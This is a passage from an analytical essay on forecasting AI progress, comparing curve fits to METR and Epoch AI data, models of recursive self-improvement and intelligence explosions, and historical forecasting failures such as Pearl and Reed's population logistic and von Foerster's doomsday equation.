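| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

We can use METR's formula to convert these figures into a rough time horizon. If the typical tasks in the two groups take 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the 50% horizon was about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. That is a doubling time of about five months. These horizons are far below METR's benchmark estimates, but the growth rate is similar.

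Naam reaches a more pessimistic conclusion from OpenAI's data by looking at tasks that agents complete 80% of the time. He finds that the horizon at that reliability grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart suggest. Neither calculation can establish the long-run trend, because the records cover only a few months and OpenAI's staff may have given the agents different kinds of task as the models improved.

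### Epoch AI's eight curves

Epoch AI's April 2026 study is the most systematic comparison of curves. It used four measures of capability: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML, a test in which models write machine-learning code.

Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure:

- a single straight line
- two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the others
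- a straight line that may bend once
- a line whose slope rises slowly, with the logarithm of time
- a quadratic
- a power law with an exponent above 1
- an exponential
- a hyperbola, which becomes infinite at a finite date

The researchers fitted each curve to the first few models, measured its errors on later ones, then added one more model to the fit and repeated this. They ranked the curves mainly by their average error over the following six months. They then left out individual models or short stretches of data to see whether the ranking changed.

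Progress sped up on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. The pair of lines predicted best across these three measures. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved about two to three times as fast as the others. But several accelerating curves also predicted individual measures well, so the study could not determine an exact growth rate.

On WeirdML, a single straight line did best. Epoch AI suggests this may be because the test gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, unlike the conditions in which developers have recently trained them. The data also include only about a year of results from before reasoning models appeared, so a change of slope would be hard to detect.

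None of the eight curves has a ceiling. The quadratic, power law, exponential, hyperbola and line with a slowly rising slope could only bend upwards. The pair of lines and the line with one bend could represent a slowdown, but would still rise forever afterwards unless the slope fell to zero. The study therefore provides good evidence about whether progress sped up, but little evidence about whether it will eventually stop.

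The time horizon data count against a single logistic curve. On a logarithmic chart, a logistic curve starts as a straight line and then falls below it, whereas the data rose above the line. The two-part model of Ge and colleagues can fit this rise because it treats reasoning as a separate source of progress. That model and Epoch AI's pair of lines describe the past similarly, but they differ on whether gains from reasoning will run out, which past results could not show.

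### Has the trend changed since 2024?

Since late 2024, the best ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year. OpenAI's own version of the index shows a rise of 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian-language report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). If 5 points correspond to one doubling of the time horizon, these rates imply a doubling every 3.7 to 4.3 months, close to recent estimates of METR's trend.

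Anthropic's models may now be improving faster than this steady rate. METR estimates that their benchmark index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). An earlier estimate of 1.7 left out some of the newest models, which Anthropic had not yet released.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* concedes that the public models alone could show a single jump at Mythos, with the same rate of progress before and after. For example, scores of 130, 135, 140, 155 and 160 rise by 5 points at every step except one. The essay argues that the unreleased internal models rule out this reading because they show that the faster growth continued.

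METR cautions that the index may exaggerate the real improvement because it measures tasks that are easy to check. It also notes that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later rate look more impressive. OpenAI's 16.4 points a year is only 17% above Epoch AI's figure, so the record does not yet show a similar change across the industry.

### Did newer tests create the acceleration of 2024?

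The acceleration that Epoch AI found may partly come from the tests. Around the time reasoning models appeared, researchers released many new benchmarks in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. If a small rise in ability raises scores more on these newer tests than on older ones, steady progress could look like acceleration.

The ECI's formula is supposed to correct for this by giving each benchmark its own slope. On average, benchmarks released since 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as those of older ones. But the fitting procedure includes a penalty that reduces the differences between slopes. Without the penalty, the ratio is about 2. If 2 is the right figure, the index overstates gains on newer tests by about a third relative to gains on older ones. Steady progress of 10 points a year would then appear to speed up to about 13. This could explain part of the acceleration,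 but not a trend two to three times as fast.

The choice of subjects could also have favoured reasoning models, if the new benchmarks concentrated on those models' strongest skills. Even perfect slope estimates would not remove this problem.

METR's time horizon may have a similar flaw. The original test combined 66 single-step tasks that take people up to 30 seconds with tasks that take at least a minute. Small gains in accuracy per step matter more in longer tasks, so progress could seem to speed up when models move from the short tasks to the long ones.

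Several findings support this account. Kwa and colleagues saw a jump in success rates at the boundary between short and long tasks. Frontier models' total scores also began to rise faster once they reached about 25%, roughly the point where the models had finished most of the short tasks. WeirdML, which has a relatively shallow slope, showed no acceleration. In the mathematics index, the only benchmark from before 2024 is 30 to 40% less discriminating than the later ones.

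Other evidence suggests that at least some of the acceleration is real. Frontier models had passed the boundary by March 2023, when GPT-4 had a horizon of several minutes. The boundary therefore does not easily explain why METR's doubling time is shorter for models released since 2024 than for those released since 2023. Epoch AI also offers another explanation for WeirdML's straight trend, that developers had not trained models for the benchmark's unusual conditions.

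Fithian found that difficulty hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Frontier models crossed most of that range in 2023 and 2024, so some of their doublings in those years were unusually easy. But horizons kept growing quickly past 30 minutes, where doublings are harder. Correcting for this difference in difficulty would make the earlier gains look smaller and the acceleration after 2024 look larger.

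Even if the tests caused all of the acceleration, the corrected ECI would show steady progress, not an approach to a ceiling. To measure the tests' effect, researchers would need to give models from before and after the change the same wide-ranging test, on which the older models score well above zero and the newer ones stay below the maximum. Epoch AI identifies the shortage of such benchmarks as the main limit on its analysis.

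## What happens when AI systems help to build their successors?

Past trends in AI come from a period when people did most of the research. If AI systems take over that work, each improvement could speed up the next, and a curve fitted to the earlier period could fail to predict later progress.

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers traces this argument to the statistician I. J. Good. In 1965, Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow.

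This conclusion needs another premise, because each improvement might be smaller than the last. An increase of 10% might lead to one of 5% in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on, in which case intelligence would never rise more than about 21% above its starting level. Chalmers calls the missing premise the proportionality thesis. It holds that an increase in a system's intelligence produces an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. He considers this premise perhaps the most promising place to attack the argument.

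But diminishing returns don't always produce a limit. If the increases were 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on, following the harmonic series, intelligence would grow without bound, but very slowly. After a million generations, it would be only about four times its starting level.

### What if returns are logarithmic?

In a blog post for CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton University, the computer scientist Edward Felten used chess to cast doubt on Good's conclusion. Chess programs' Elo ratings had risen in a nearly straight line for more than 30 years, although computing power and the performance of chess algorithms had both grown exponentially. If designing machines is like playing chess, exponentially more intelligent designers would get only linearly better at designing. Felten wrote this as

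dI/dt = k ln I

where I is intelligence, t is time and k is a constant. A machine with an intelligence of 10,000 would then improve only twice as fast as one with an intelligence of 100. Over a long time T, intelligence would grow roughly as T log T, which Felten describes as "barely more than linear". He finds this plausible but doesn't claim to know that it is true.

Growth of this kind eventually exceeds any fixed level, and even any linear trend, however steep, but it would not be an explosion.

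Other versions of logarithmic returns do lead to a limit. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) describes a position he calls the "intelligence fizzle". An AI that puts work w into improving itself gets a return of log(w), reinvesting that return gives log(w + log(w)), and so on. If w is 1,000, the returns are 6.908, 6.915 and 6.915, and they barely change after that. Under Felten's rule with k = 1, a machine that starts at 1,000 reaches 1,006.9, 1,013.8 and 1,020.7 after one, two and three years. The fizzle levels off because each round only replaces the previous return with a slightly better one, whereas Felten's rule adds each gain to all the earlier ones.

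The philosopher David Thorstad has also used hardware trends in his argument, according to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his paper. The number of transistors in the best circuits grew by a factor of about 33 million between 1972 and 2022. But exponential improvements in hardware produced only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling.

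Like Felten's argument, this one depends on how we measure performance, because the same chess progress is exponential when measured in winning odds. Anyone arguing from chess has to explain why skill at designing AI should behave like a rating rather than like those odds.

Yudkowsky doubts that any one historical curve can settle the question. Better software let the chess program Deep Rybka 3 reach a rating about 500 points above that of IBM's Deep Blue with about a fifth of the computing power. Intel's research spending and the speed of its chips both grew exponentially, but chip speed doubled in less time. Human evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as it took for the step before, though Yudkowsky calls this comparison greatly oversimplified.

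He also points out that people achieved all recorded technological progress with essentially the same brains. An AI could use its discoveries to improve its own thinking, so he expects it to progress faster than the historical curves imply. This is a good reason to doubt a simple extrapolation, but we can't infer from it how much faster progress would be, or whether new discoveries would become harder at the same time.

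### The growth equation

A common way to model this feedback, which *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* examines in detail, is the equation

dA/dt = kA^r

Here A is capability, k is a positive constant, and r sets how strongly present capability affects the speed of progress. Doubling capability doubles the speed of progress if r is 1, quadruples it if r is 2, and halves it if r is −1.

When r is not 1, the solution is

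A^(1−r) = A₀^(1−r) + (1 − r)kt

where A₀ is the starting level. If r is below 1, the right-hand side rises forever, and so does A. If r is above 1, the right-hand side falls to zero at a finite date. A is then raised to a negative power on the left, so it must go to infinity on that date. This is a finite-time singularity.

The table shows what happens when A starts at 1 and initially rises at a rate of 0.1 a year.

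| r | How capability grows in the long run | After 5 years | After 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | As the square root of time | 1.41 | 3.3 |
| 0 | In a straight line | 1.50 | 6 |
| 0.5 | As the square of time | 1.56 | 12 |
| 0.9 | As the tenth power of time | 1.63 | 58 |
| 1 | Exponentially | 1.65 | 148 |
| 1.1 | To infinity in year 100 | 1.67 | 1,024 |
| 2 | To infinity in year 10 | 2.00 | – |

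After five years, the results for 0.9, 1 and 1.1 differ by less than 3%, far too little to detect with current capability measures.

No value of r produces a ceiling. Even if r is −999, A grows roughly as the thousandth root of time and eventually passes every level. A forecaster who fits this equation therefore assumes that capability is unbounded. To include a ceiling K, we have to add a term that slows growth as A approaches K. For example, dA/dt = kA − kA²/K gives the logistic curve.

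### Estimating the returns to software research

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson tried to estimate how strong the feedback would be if AI systems took over all AI research while the amount of hardware stayed fixed.

In the simplest example, one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and each doubling of software efficiency lets the same hardware run twice as many researchers. The first doubling takes two papers, and therefore two months. If the next two doublings take 6 and 18 papers, they last 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows down. If each doubling instead takes 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the next two last 1.5 and 1.125 months, and infinitely many doublings fit into eight months. Research gets harder in both cases, but progress speeds up only if the number of researchers grows faster than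 the number of papers each doubling takes.

Eth and Davidson summarise this balance as the number of times software doubles whenever the total research done so far doubles. They call this number r, but it differs from the exponent in the growth equation, so we can write it as ρ. If S is the level of software and R is the total research done so far, then S is proportional to R^ρ. With hardware fixed and research automated, R grows at a rate proportional to S. Combining the two gives

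dS/dt = kS^(2 − 1/ρ)

When ρ is 1, the exponent is also 1, so software improves exponentially. Any higher value of ρ gives a singularity.

We can estimate ρ from human research by comparing how fast algorithms have improved with how fast research effort has grown. Most of the estimates that Eth and Davidson collected come from Epoch AI.

| Field | Estimate of ρ |
|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 (range 0.8 to 2.4) |
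| Chess | 0.8 |
| Data efficiency in reinforcement learning | 1.6 |
| Solving logical constraints | 3.5 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Algorithms in general | About 4 |

The data behind these figures are weak. For image recognition, Epoch AI used the number of researchers as a stand-in for research effort, and measured the cost of training a system rather than running it. For algorithms in general, Eth and Davidson divided a typical improvement of 28% a year by growth of about 7% a year in American programming jobs and computer science degrees. They say this estimate should be treated with particular caution.

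Eth and Davidson then adjusted the estimates upwards to account for omitted improvements, such as better prompting and entirely new capabilities. Their best guess for ρ was between 1 and 4. But past researchers also had more computing power every year, so some of the progress credited to their ideas may have come from larger experiments. To allow for fixed hardware, Eth and Davidson lowered the range to between 0.5 and 2.

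This range includes very different outcomes. Suppose software first doubles in a month. If ρ is 0.5, it improves by the same amount each month and is 13 times as good after a year. If ρ is 2, each doubling takes about 71% as long as the last, and software reaches infinity after about 3.4 months. Progress can also be fast while slowing down. If ρ is 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, but software still improves more than thirtyfold in the first year.

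### Could a lack of computing power stop the feedback?

Eth and Davidson suggest several ways to work around a shortage of computing power. More efficient algorithms reduce the computing power that experiments need, and AI researchers could choose their experiments more carefully or run small ones and extrapolate. OpenAI, for example, predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power.

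These methods would help less if the best algorithms work only at large scale. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, illustrate this with an extreme case:

C = min(A, T) × T

In this example, C is capability, A is the quality of algorithms and T is training compute. If T stays at 100, better algorithms raise capability until A also reaches 100 and capability reaches 10,000. After that, even a singularity in algorithms would not raise capability further until developers obtained more training compute.

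Training time is another obstacle, since the most powerful models take months to train. Developers could use some of each gain in efficiency to shorten training. With a thirtyfold gain, for instance, they could make training runs a third as long and still use ten times as much effective compute. But if there is a limit to how short training can become, the mathematics of the whole process changes.

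### Progress in rounds

The growth equation treats improvement as continuous, as though a slightly better AI could immediately speed up the work on its successor. In practice, someone has to find an improvement, build it into a system and put that system to work. Ord therefore models progress as a series of rounds. Round n takes time T_n and adds ΔA_n to capability.

Any finite number of rounds, each with a finite gain, leaves capability at a finite level. Capability can become infinite by a certain date only if infinitely many rounds finish before it, so the durations must have a finite sum. The gains must also have an infinite sum, because otherwise capability would approach a limit even after infinitely many rounds. If both conditions hold, capability passes every level by the date when the durations run out. Ord's theorem is that a singularity occurs exactly when

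ΣT_n is finite and ΣΔA_n is infinite

Even very large gains can't make A infinite in a finite time if the rounds shorten too slowly. In one of Ord's examples, every round multiplies A by 2^A and round n takes 1/n years. If A starts at 1, the first three rounds raise it to 2, 8 and 2,048. After the fourth, just over two years in, it has 620 digits. But the durations form the harmonic series, which has no finite sum, so only finitely many rounds finish by any date and A is still finite.

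In his contrasting example, round n adds only 1/n and takes 1/n^1.01 years. The gains add up without limit, but all the rounds together take only about 100.6 years, so there is a singularity at that point. One second before it, A has risen by only about 2,200. This singularity would have no practical importance until the final instant, while the process without a singularity would have surpassed any conceivable need almost a century earlier.

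If rounds can't become shorter than some minimum, such as a day or even a second, only finitely many fit before any date, so a singularity is impossible however large the gains. In the row of the growth table where r is 2, capability becomes infinite in year 10. If the same rule operates in yearly rounds, each adding 0.1A², capability still grows much faster than exponentially but stays finite. It is only about 6 in year 10, passes 16,000 in year 15 and has more than 100 digits by year 20.

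Ord thinks it very likely that each round of improvement has a minimum duration. Designing a successor to today's most advanced chipmaking machines could take decades, and improving the main stage of model training takes months. An AI can redesign the software around itself in seconds, but he expects the gains from this to run out quickly if the model itself doesn't change.

His model gives a reason to expect several phases of growth. Capability first grows exponentially at the speed of human research. As AI shortens the rounds, growth becomes faster than exponential. When the rounds can't get any shorter, growth may become exponential again, at a faster rate than before, and it finally levels off near a ceiling. Capability could therefore still plateau after a period of falling doubling times. Even a constant speed-up could be dangerous, since research that ran ten times as fast would make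 a decade of progress each year.

### Why can't measured returns settle the outcome?

Suppose we know how fast capability grows at each level, and write this rate as f(A). The time needed to rise by a small amount dA is dA/f(A). Adding up these times over all levels gives the date of a singularity in the continuous model:

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to infinity

If the integral is finite, there is a singularity. We can measure f(A) only up to the present level, but the integral also depends on its values at all higher levels. Suppose f(A) equals A² up to a capability of 1,000 and A after that. A forecaster who measured it below 1,000 would predict a singularity, but growth would become exponential above that level. If f(A) instead equals the square root of A up to 1,000 and A² after that, growth would be slow at first but still end in a singularity.

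A rising growth rate isn't enough to produce a singularity, in which capability would become infinite by a finite date. If capability grows by 10% in the first month, 20% in the second, 30% in the third and so on, it multiplies about 310 times in a year but is still finite on every date. Ord recommends that developers report how long each round of improvement takes, because growth rates and doubling times alone can't show whether a singularity is possible.

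### Where might the process level off?

A ceiling could stop the process at very different levels. Ord distinguishes six sources:

- Intelligence itself may have limits. Even a perfect reasoner would have to do experiments to learn about the world, and could not predict some chaotic systems.
- Resources are limited. The solar system has only one of the galaxy's roughly 200 billion stars, and expanding beyond it would be slow.
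- The hardware may be limited, because the best possible silicon chip could fall far short of what physics allows.
- The algorithms may be limited, since neural networks may not be the best design.
- The training data may lack information about many subjects, especially things that people rarely put into words.
- The first AI in the series may have weaknesses that stall progress before any of these other limits apply.

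A new kind of chip or algorithm could remove some of these ceilings, so a plateau would not prove that AI had reached the limits of intelligence. Two developers with different starting systems could plateau at different levels of capability.

### Is the loop self-sustaining yet?

Cunningham and his co-authors, who include economists and METR researchers, looked for signs of a "self-sustaining acceleration". They define this as progress that keeps speeding up even if the number of human researchers, computing power and other outside inputs stay fixed. In the growth equation, this means that r is above 1 at the current level of capability.

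They trace an improvement through one pass of the loop. They assume that research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both tripled each year, so 1% more effort leads to about 1% more efficiency. From Epoch AI's data, they estimate that 1% more efficiency raises a model's ECI score by about 0.065 points. To sustain the loop, that gain must increase research effort by at least another 1%, which is equivalent to about 15% per ECI point.

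The best available evidence suggests a smaller effect. Cunningham and colleagues report that staff surveyed for the system card of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's report on its tests of the model, thought the model made them about four times as productive. The researchers compared this with early 2025, when studies had not clearly shown any benefit from AI. Anthropic's models improved by about 16 ECI points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. A fourfold increase over 16 points is about 9% per point, which is below the threshold.

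The true figure may be lower still. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold estimate is very likely too high. Research effort also grows by less than staff productivity if experiments need computing power as well as staff time. In a METR survey, technical workers reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, which would be only 2 to 4% per point.

However, an average can hide a recent increase. If productivity doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four, the effect would have risen from about 6% to 19% per point, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues believe the effect is increasing and don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

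The threshold is also uncertain. The researchers used an estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, but they also list an estimate of tenfold growth. If they had used that figure and changed nothing else, the threshold would be about 7%, and an effect of 9% would be enough. But OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding agents grew a hundredfold in six months. If total research effort is growing faster than the calculation assumes, returns to research are lower and the threshold is higher.

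Other evidence from Anthropic is mixed. Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people in 64% of comparisons, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. According to recent system cards, models generally beat people who have 8 to 40 hours to work on an optimisation problem, but often fail at complex debugging.

This unevenness could produce a short burst of progress. If two equally expensive processes make up the cost of training and AI can improve only one of them, making that process infinitely efficient would only halve the total cost. Cunningham and colleagues also consider it plausible that AI will accelerate at tasks with easily checked answers, such as coding and mathematics, well before it accelerates at others.

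Their calculation also leaves out some feedback. Better models bring in revenue, which developers can spend on more computing power and data. That spending could sustain an acceleration that software research alone could not. To improve the estimate, the researchers want AI companies to publish how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending among staff, experiments and running AI systems, and what share of technical advances those systems produce.

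## How should forecasts be made when several curves fit?

When several curves fit equally well, a forecaster can err by predicting a ceiling that growth soon passes or by extending growth that is about to slow. Forecasters outside AI have long made both mistakes, and some of their forecasts are old enough to check.

### Ceilings set too low

Pearl and Reed (1920), in *On the Rate of Growth of the Population of the United States*, fitted a logistic curve to the census counts from 1790 to 1910. They assumed that a population grows in proportion to its present size and to the land's unused capacity to support people. The fitted ceiling was 197 million, a little over twice the 1910 population of 92 million. The inflection point was 1914, four years after the last count. Logistic fits tend to place the inflection point near the end of the data.

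The curve forecast the next three censuses well. It was 1.6% too high in 1920, 0.25% too low in 1930 and 3.7% too high in 1940, according to Pearl, Reed and Kish in *The Logistic Curve and the Census Count of 1940* (1940). They then refitted the curve with the three new counts, which lowered its ceiling to 184 million. The table compares both curves with later counts from Texas A&M University's *U.S. Population Data*, in millions.

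| Year | Curve of 1920 | Curve of 1940 | Census |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 148.7 | 143.8 | 151.3 |
| 1960 | 159.2 | 153.0 | 179.3 |
| 1970 | 167.9 | 160.4 | 203.2 |
| 2000 | 184.7 | 174.3 | 281.4 |
| Ceiling | 197.3 | 184.0 | – |

More data made the forecast worse because the population had grown by 16% in the 1920s but by only 7% in the 1930s, and the refit lowered the ceiling to match a slowdown that proved temporary. By 1970 the population had passed both ceilings. A logistic fit to all the counts up to 2000, also from Texas A&M University, has a ceiling of 443 million.

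Pearl and Reed said that fitting a curve cannot demonstrate the law behind it, and that their forecast assumed "no cataclysmic alteration of circumstances" (passages reprinted in Shulman, 1997, *Using Original Sources to Teach the Logistic Equation*). *Verhulst-type equation and the universal pattern for global population growth* attributes the faster growth after 1930 to the United States being an open system, unlike the world as a whole. It also credits Pearl and Reed with the idea that a population may follow a series of logistic curves, each taking over well before the previous one has levelled off. Fitting one curve in such a series would give an estimated ceiling that never takes effect.

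Experts have also repeatedly proposed limits to human life expectancy. In 1928, Louis Dublin calculated from American data that it could not exceed 64.75 years. He had no figures for New Zealand, where non-Māori women had already reached 65.93 years in 1921. In 1990, Jay Olshansky and colleagues wrote that remaining life expectancy at age 50 should not exceed 35 years, but Japanese women passed that limit in 1996. In *Broken limits to life expectancy* (2002), Oeppen and Vaupel found that populations had exceeded the limits published between 1928 and 1990 an average of five years after publication.

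Over the same period, women's life expectancy in the leading country rose in an almost straight line, by nearly three months a year for 160 years, from about 45 years in 1840 to almost 85. Its annual percentage growth therefore fell from about 0.54% to 0.29%, but the rise showed no sign of a plateau. Oeppen and Vaupel extended the line to a record of 100 years in about 2060. A critic told the Los Angeles Times that they were "completely ignoring the biology", and their forecast is still untested.

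A single miss may be bad luck, but a long run of misses in the same direction is strong evidence that a forecasting method is biased. Forecasters can spot such a run by keeping old forecasts next to the results. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander describes how the International Energy Agency's *World Energy Outlook* forecast year after year that new solar installations would level off, while they kept growing at about the same rate. He describes a similar run of wrong United Nations projections that falling birth rates would soon stabilise. His main example from AI is the logistic fit by Ge and colleagues to METR's time horizons.

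### Growth extended too far

In 1960, the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues published an equation that put world population at infinity on 13 November 2026. They had fitted it to 24 estimates covering about 2,000 years:

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here N is the number of people and t is the year. The researchers reasoned that because people cooperate, a larger population can overcome more of the obstacles to its own growth. In the growth equation used for self-improving AI, dA/dt = kA^r, their fit corresponds to an r of about 2, which produces a finite-time singularity. The typical error over the 2,000 years was only 7%, and they gave the date a margin of five and a half years.

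Von Foerster used his equation to draw attention to population growth, according to TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960). He did not expect the population to become infinite. IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) reports that the equation was more accurate than many demographic projections in the 1970s and 1980s, and that the actual population fell below its predictions only from about 1993. For the start of 2026, the equation gives 205 billion people, while the actual population is about 8.3 billion.

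The cause of the failure appeared long before the curve stopped fitting. *1960* (Alexander, 2019) describes a loop in which more people produced more technology, which in turn supported more people. The loop weakened in the 1960s, when population growth slowed, but total population stayed close to the curve for another three decades because it depended mostly on past growth. Forecasters would have had much earlier warning from birth rates than from the curve's fit. The equivalent for AI would be to track spending and the supply of chips and training data as well as benchmark scores.

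The stated margin of error was no protection either, because it covered only the uncertainty in the date if the equation was right, not the chance that the equation was wrong.

### A ceiling that held

The airspeed record is an example of growth that stopped. According to Alexander's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, it rose through three or four generations of technology, from propellers to jets, each of which improved until it reached its limits. The last generation reached about 3,500 km/h, a record that still stands.

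The ceiling was partly economic, since the series of curves ended when nobody had enough reason to pay for the next technology. Alexander suggests that an engineer could have worked out the limit of the last engines and an economist could have predicted that no country would fund a replacement. They could have done this from knowledge of aircraft and budgets, without fitting a sigmoid to past records.

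We can't tell from these cases which mistake is more common, because people remember forecasts that failed spectacularly. Alexander chose his examples for a "hall of fame" of premature ceilings. The five-year average for life-expectancy limits leaves out the more recent limits that were still unbroken in 2002. Correct predictions that an industry would stop growing rarely become famous. To estimate how often each mistake happens, researchers would have to collect forecasts before anyone knows the results.

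The cases are better evidence of how long a wrong curve can remain useful. The 1920 logistic was within 4% of every census for 30 years, and von Foerster's equation also did well for about three decades, but this did not mean that either curve had the right long-run shape.

### How long does an unexplained trend last?

Alexander proposes Lindy's Law as a default for trends that nobody understands. Under this law, a process will continue, on average, for about as long as it has already lasted. He dates the current era of AI progress from 2019, so in May 2026 he expected the trend to last another seven years, with a 22% chance that it would end within two.

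The calculation assumes that we are observing the trend at a random point in its life. Let a be its present age, and let u be the fraction of its life that has passed, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. Its total life is then a/u. The trend lasts at least t more years if a/u is at least a + t, which means that u is at most a/(a + t). So

P(at least t more years) = a/(a + t)

With a = 7 and t = 2, this is 7/9, or 78%, which leaves a 22% chance that the trend ends sooner.

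| Further years | Chance that the trend has ended |
|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5% |
| 2 | 22% |
| 7 | 50% |
| 21 | 75% |
| 63 | 90% |
| 693 | 99% |

The median is seven more years, since the trend is equally likely to end before or after that point, but the mean is infinite. To find the mean number of full years remaining, we add the chance that the trend lasts at least one more year, the chance that it lasts at least two, and so on, which gives 7/8 + 7/9 + 7/10 + ⋯. This sum is seven times the harmonic series without its first seven terms, so it grows without limit.

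Alexander uses "on average" in one place and "median" in another, and the difference affects the answer. If the chance of lasting t more years is instead (a/(a + t))², the mean is exactly seven more years, but the median is 2.9, and the trend has a 40% chance of ending within two years. Both formulas come from Pareto distributions, the family Alexander assumed, and he admits that he doesn't know what this assumption means for AI.

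The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott used the same reasoning on the Berlin Wall, according to Scientific American. The wall was eight years old when he visited. He gave a 50% chance that he had arrived in the middle half of its life, which meant it would fall between 2.67 and 24 years later. It fell 20 years later. For a seven-year-old AI trend, the equivalent range is 2.3 to 21 more years. In 1993, Gott also predicted when 44 New York stage shows would close. By the time he published a book about it in 2001, 37 had closed, all within his ranges.

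One of the rule's weaknesses when we apply it to AI is that the answer depends on which start date we choose. If we start in 2012, when neural networks began to win image-recognition contests, the trend was 14 years old in 2026 and the chance that it ends within two years is 12.5%. If we start with the faster progress that came with reasoning models in late 2024, the chance is more than 50%.

The moment of observation may not be random either. When spending on a trend reaches new records or a new product disappoints, people start to ask whether the trend will end. Gott could reasonably say that the Berlin Wall's future had not determined when he visited it, but it is harder to say the same about the timing of a debate over AI investment.

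We also know more about AI than the rule allows for. Spending on AI hardware grows by a factor of about 2.5 a year, according to the Google DeepMind estimate given earlier, and seven more years at that rate would multiply it by about 610. A forecaster can ask whether investors could plausibly provide that much. Alexander accepts this, and recommends the default only for people who distrust detailed models.

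The 22% covers any change in the trend's shape, including a speed-up, so the chance of a slowdown within two years must be lower, and the chance of a permanent ceiling lower still.

Von Foerster's equation is an example of how badly the default rule can fail. In 1960, the pattern had held for about 1,960 years, so the rule gave it less than a 2% chance of ending by 1993. This is a single case, chosen because the forecast failed, and events with a 2% chance do happen. But the long record did not help detect a change in family size that was about to begin.

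Alexander argues that anyone who says AI will never reach some worrying level must either present a model of what will stop it or explain why the default doesn't apply. It is fair to ask the same of anyone who expects progress to stall this year, which has a one in eight chance under the default, and of anyone who is sure that the trend will last another decade, which has only a 41% chance.

### Weighting several curves

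A forecaster doesn't have to pick one curve. An alternative is to give each a probability and adjust the probabilities as results arrive.

In a made-up example, two models each start with a weight of 50%. One predicts that the next AI system will have a time horizon of 4 hours, and the other predicts 8. Under each model, the logarithm of the true horizon follows a bell curve centered on the prediction, with a standard deviation of one doubling. The new system turns out to have a horizon of 12 hours.

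We measure each model's miss in doublings, z = log₂(observed/predicted). We then score how well the model anticipated the result by the height of the bell curve at z, which is proportional to e^(−z²/2). To get the new weights, we multiply each model's starting weight by its score and rescale the products to add up to 100%.

| Prediction | Starting weight | Miss in doublings | e^(−z²/2) | New weight |
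|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 50% | 1.58 | 0.28 | 25% |
| 8 hours | 50% | 0.58 | 0.84 | 75% |

Now suppose the models predict 8 and 32 hours for the following year, with the same error. The chance of a horizon above 16 hours is 16% under the first model and 84% under the second. The combined chance rises from 50% with the old weights to 67% with the new ones.

The weights depend heavily on the size of the assumed error. The same result would raise the second model's weight to about 99% if the error were half a doubling, but only to 57% if it were two doublings. A forecaster who underestimates measurement noise will therefore become confident in one curve much too quickly.

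The weights also show only how well each model does relative to the others on the list. Both models in the example predicted too low a horizon, which might mean that neither is right. If we add a third model that predicts 16 hours and start all three with equal weights, the third ends up with 45% of the weight, and the one that predicts 8 hours falls from 75% to 41%. It is sensible to reserve some probability for curves that nobody has thought of.

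Weighting the curves helps least when any ceiling is far above current results. The curves then make nearly the same near-term predictions, so new results barely change the weights. The long-range forecast therefore depends mainly on the starting weights, which should be based on evidence about data, money, chips and training methods.

The forecaster should also report each curve's prediction separately. If one curve predicts 10 hours and the other 1,000, their average is 505 hours, which is unlikely under either model.

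### Naming a level and a date

The claim "AI progress will slow down" is almost impossible to check, because progress may slow on one scale and speed up on another. A testable version would include a measure, a level, a date and a probability, such as a 70% chance that no AI system will have a 50% time horizon above 200 hours on METR's tasks by the end of 2027. Forecasters should also specify how to judge the forecast if METR changes its tasks or stops publishing results.

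Vague definitions can move a forecast by decades. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* cites a 2023 survey of AI academics in which the median date for human-level AI was 2047 or 2116, depending on the definition. Two people who disagree about the date may therefore have different systems in mind. Answers also changed when researchers asked how likely a milestone was by a given year instead of asking for the year that matched a given probability.

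Forecasters should state exceptions just as precisely. Olshansky's limit applied unless there were "major breakthroughs" in controlling ageing, and Pearl and Reed's forecast assumed no drastic change in conditions. After the miss in 1940, Pearl and colleagues could not tell whether the miss was a fluctuation or the start of a new trend, and said they would have to wait for the 1950 census. A forecaster who expects AI to plateau "unless there is a breakthrough" should say in advance what would count as one. Otherwise, they can excuse a failed forecast by calling any new training method that breaks the ceiling a breakthrough.

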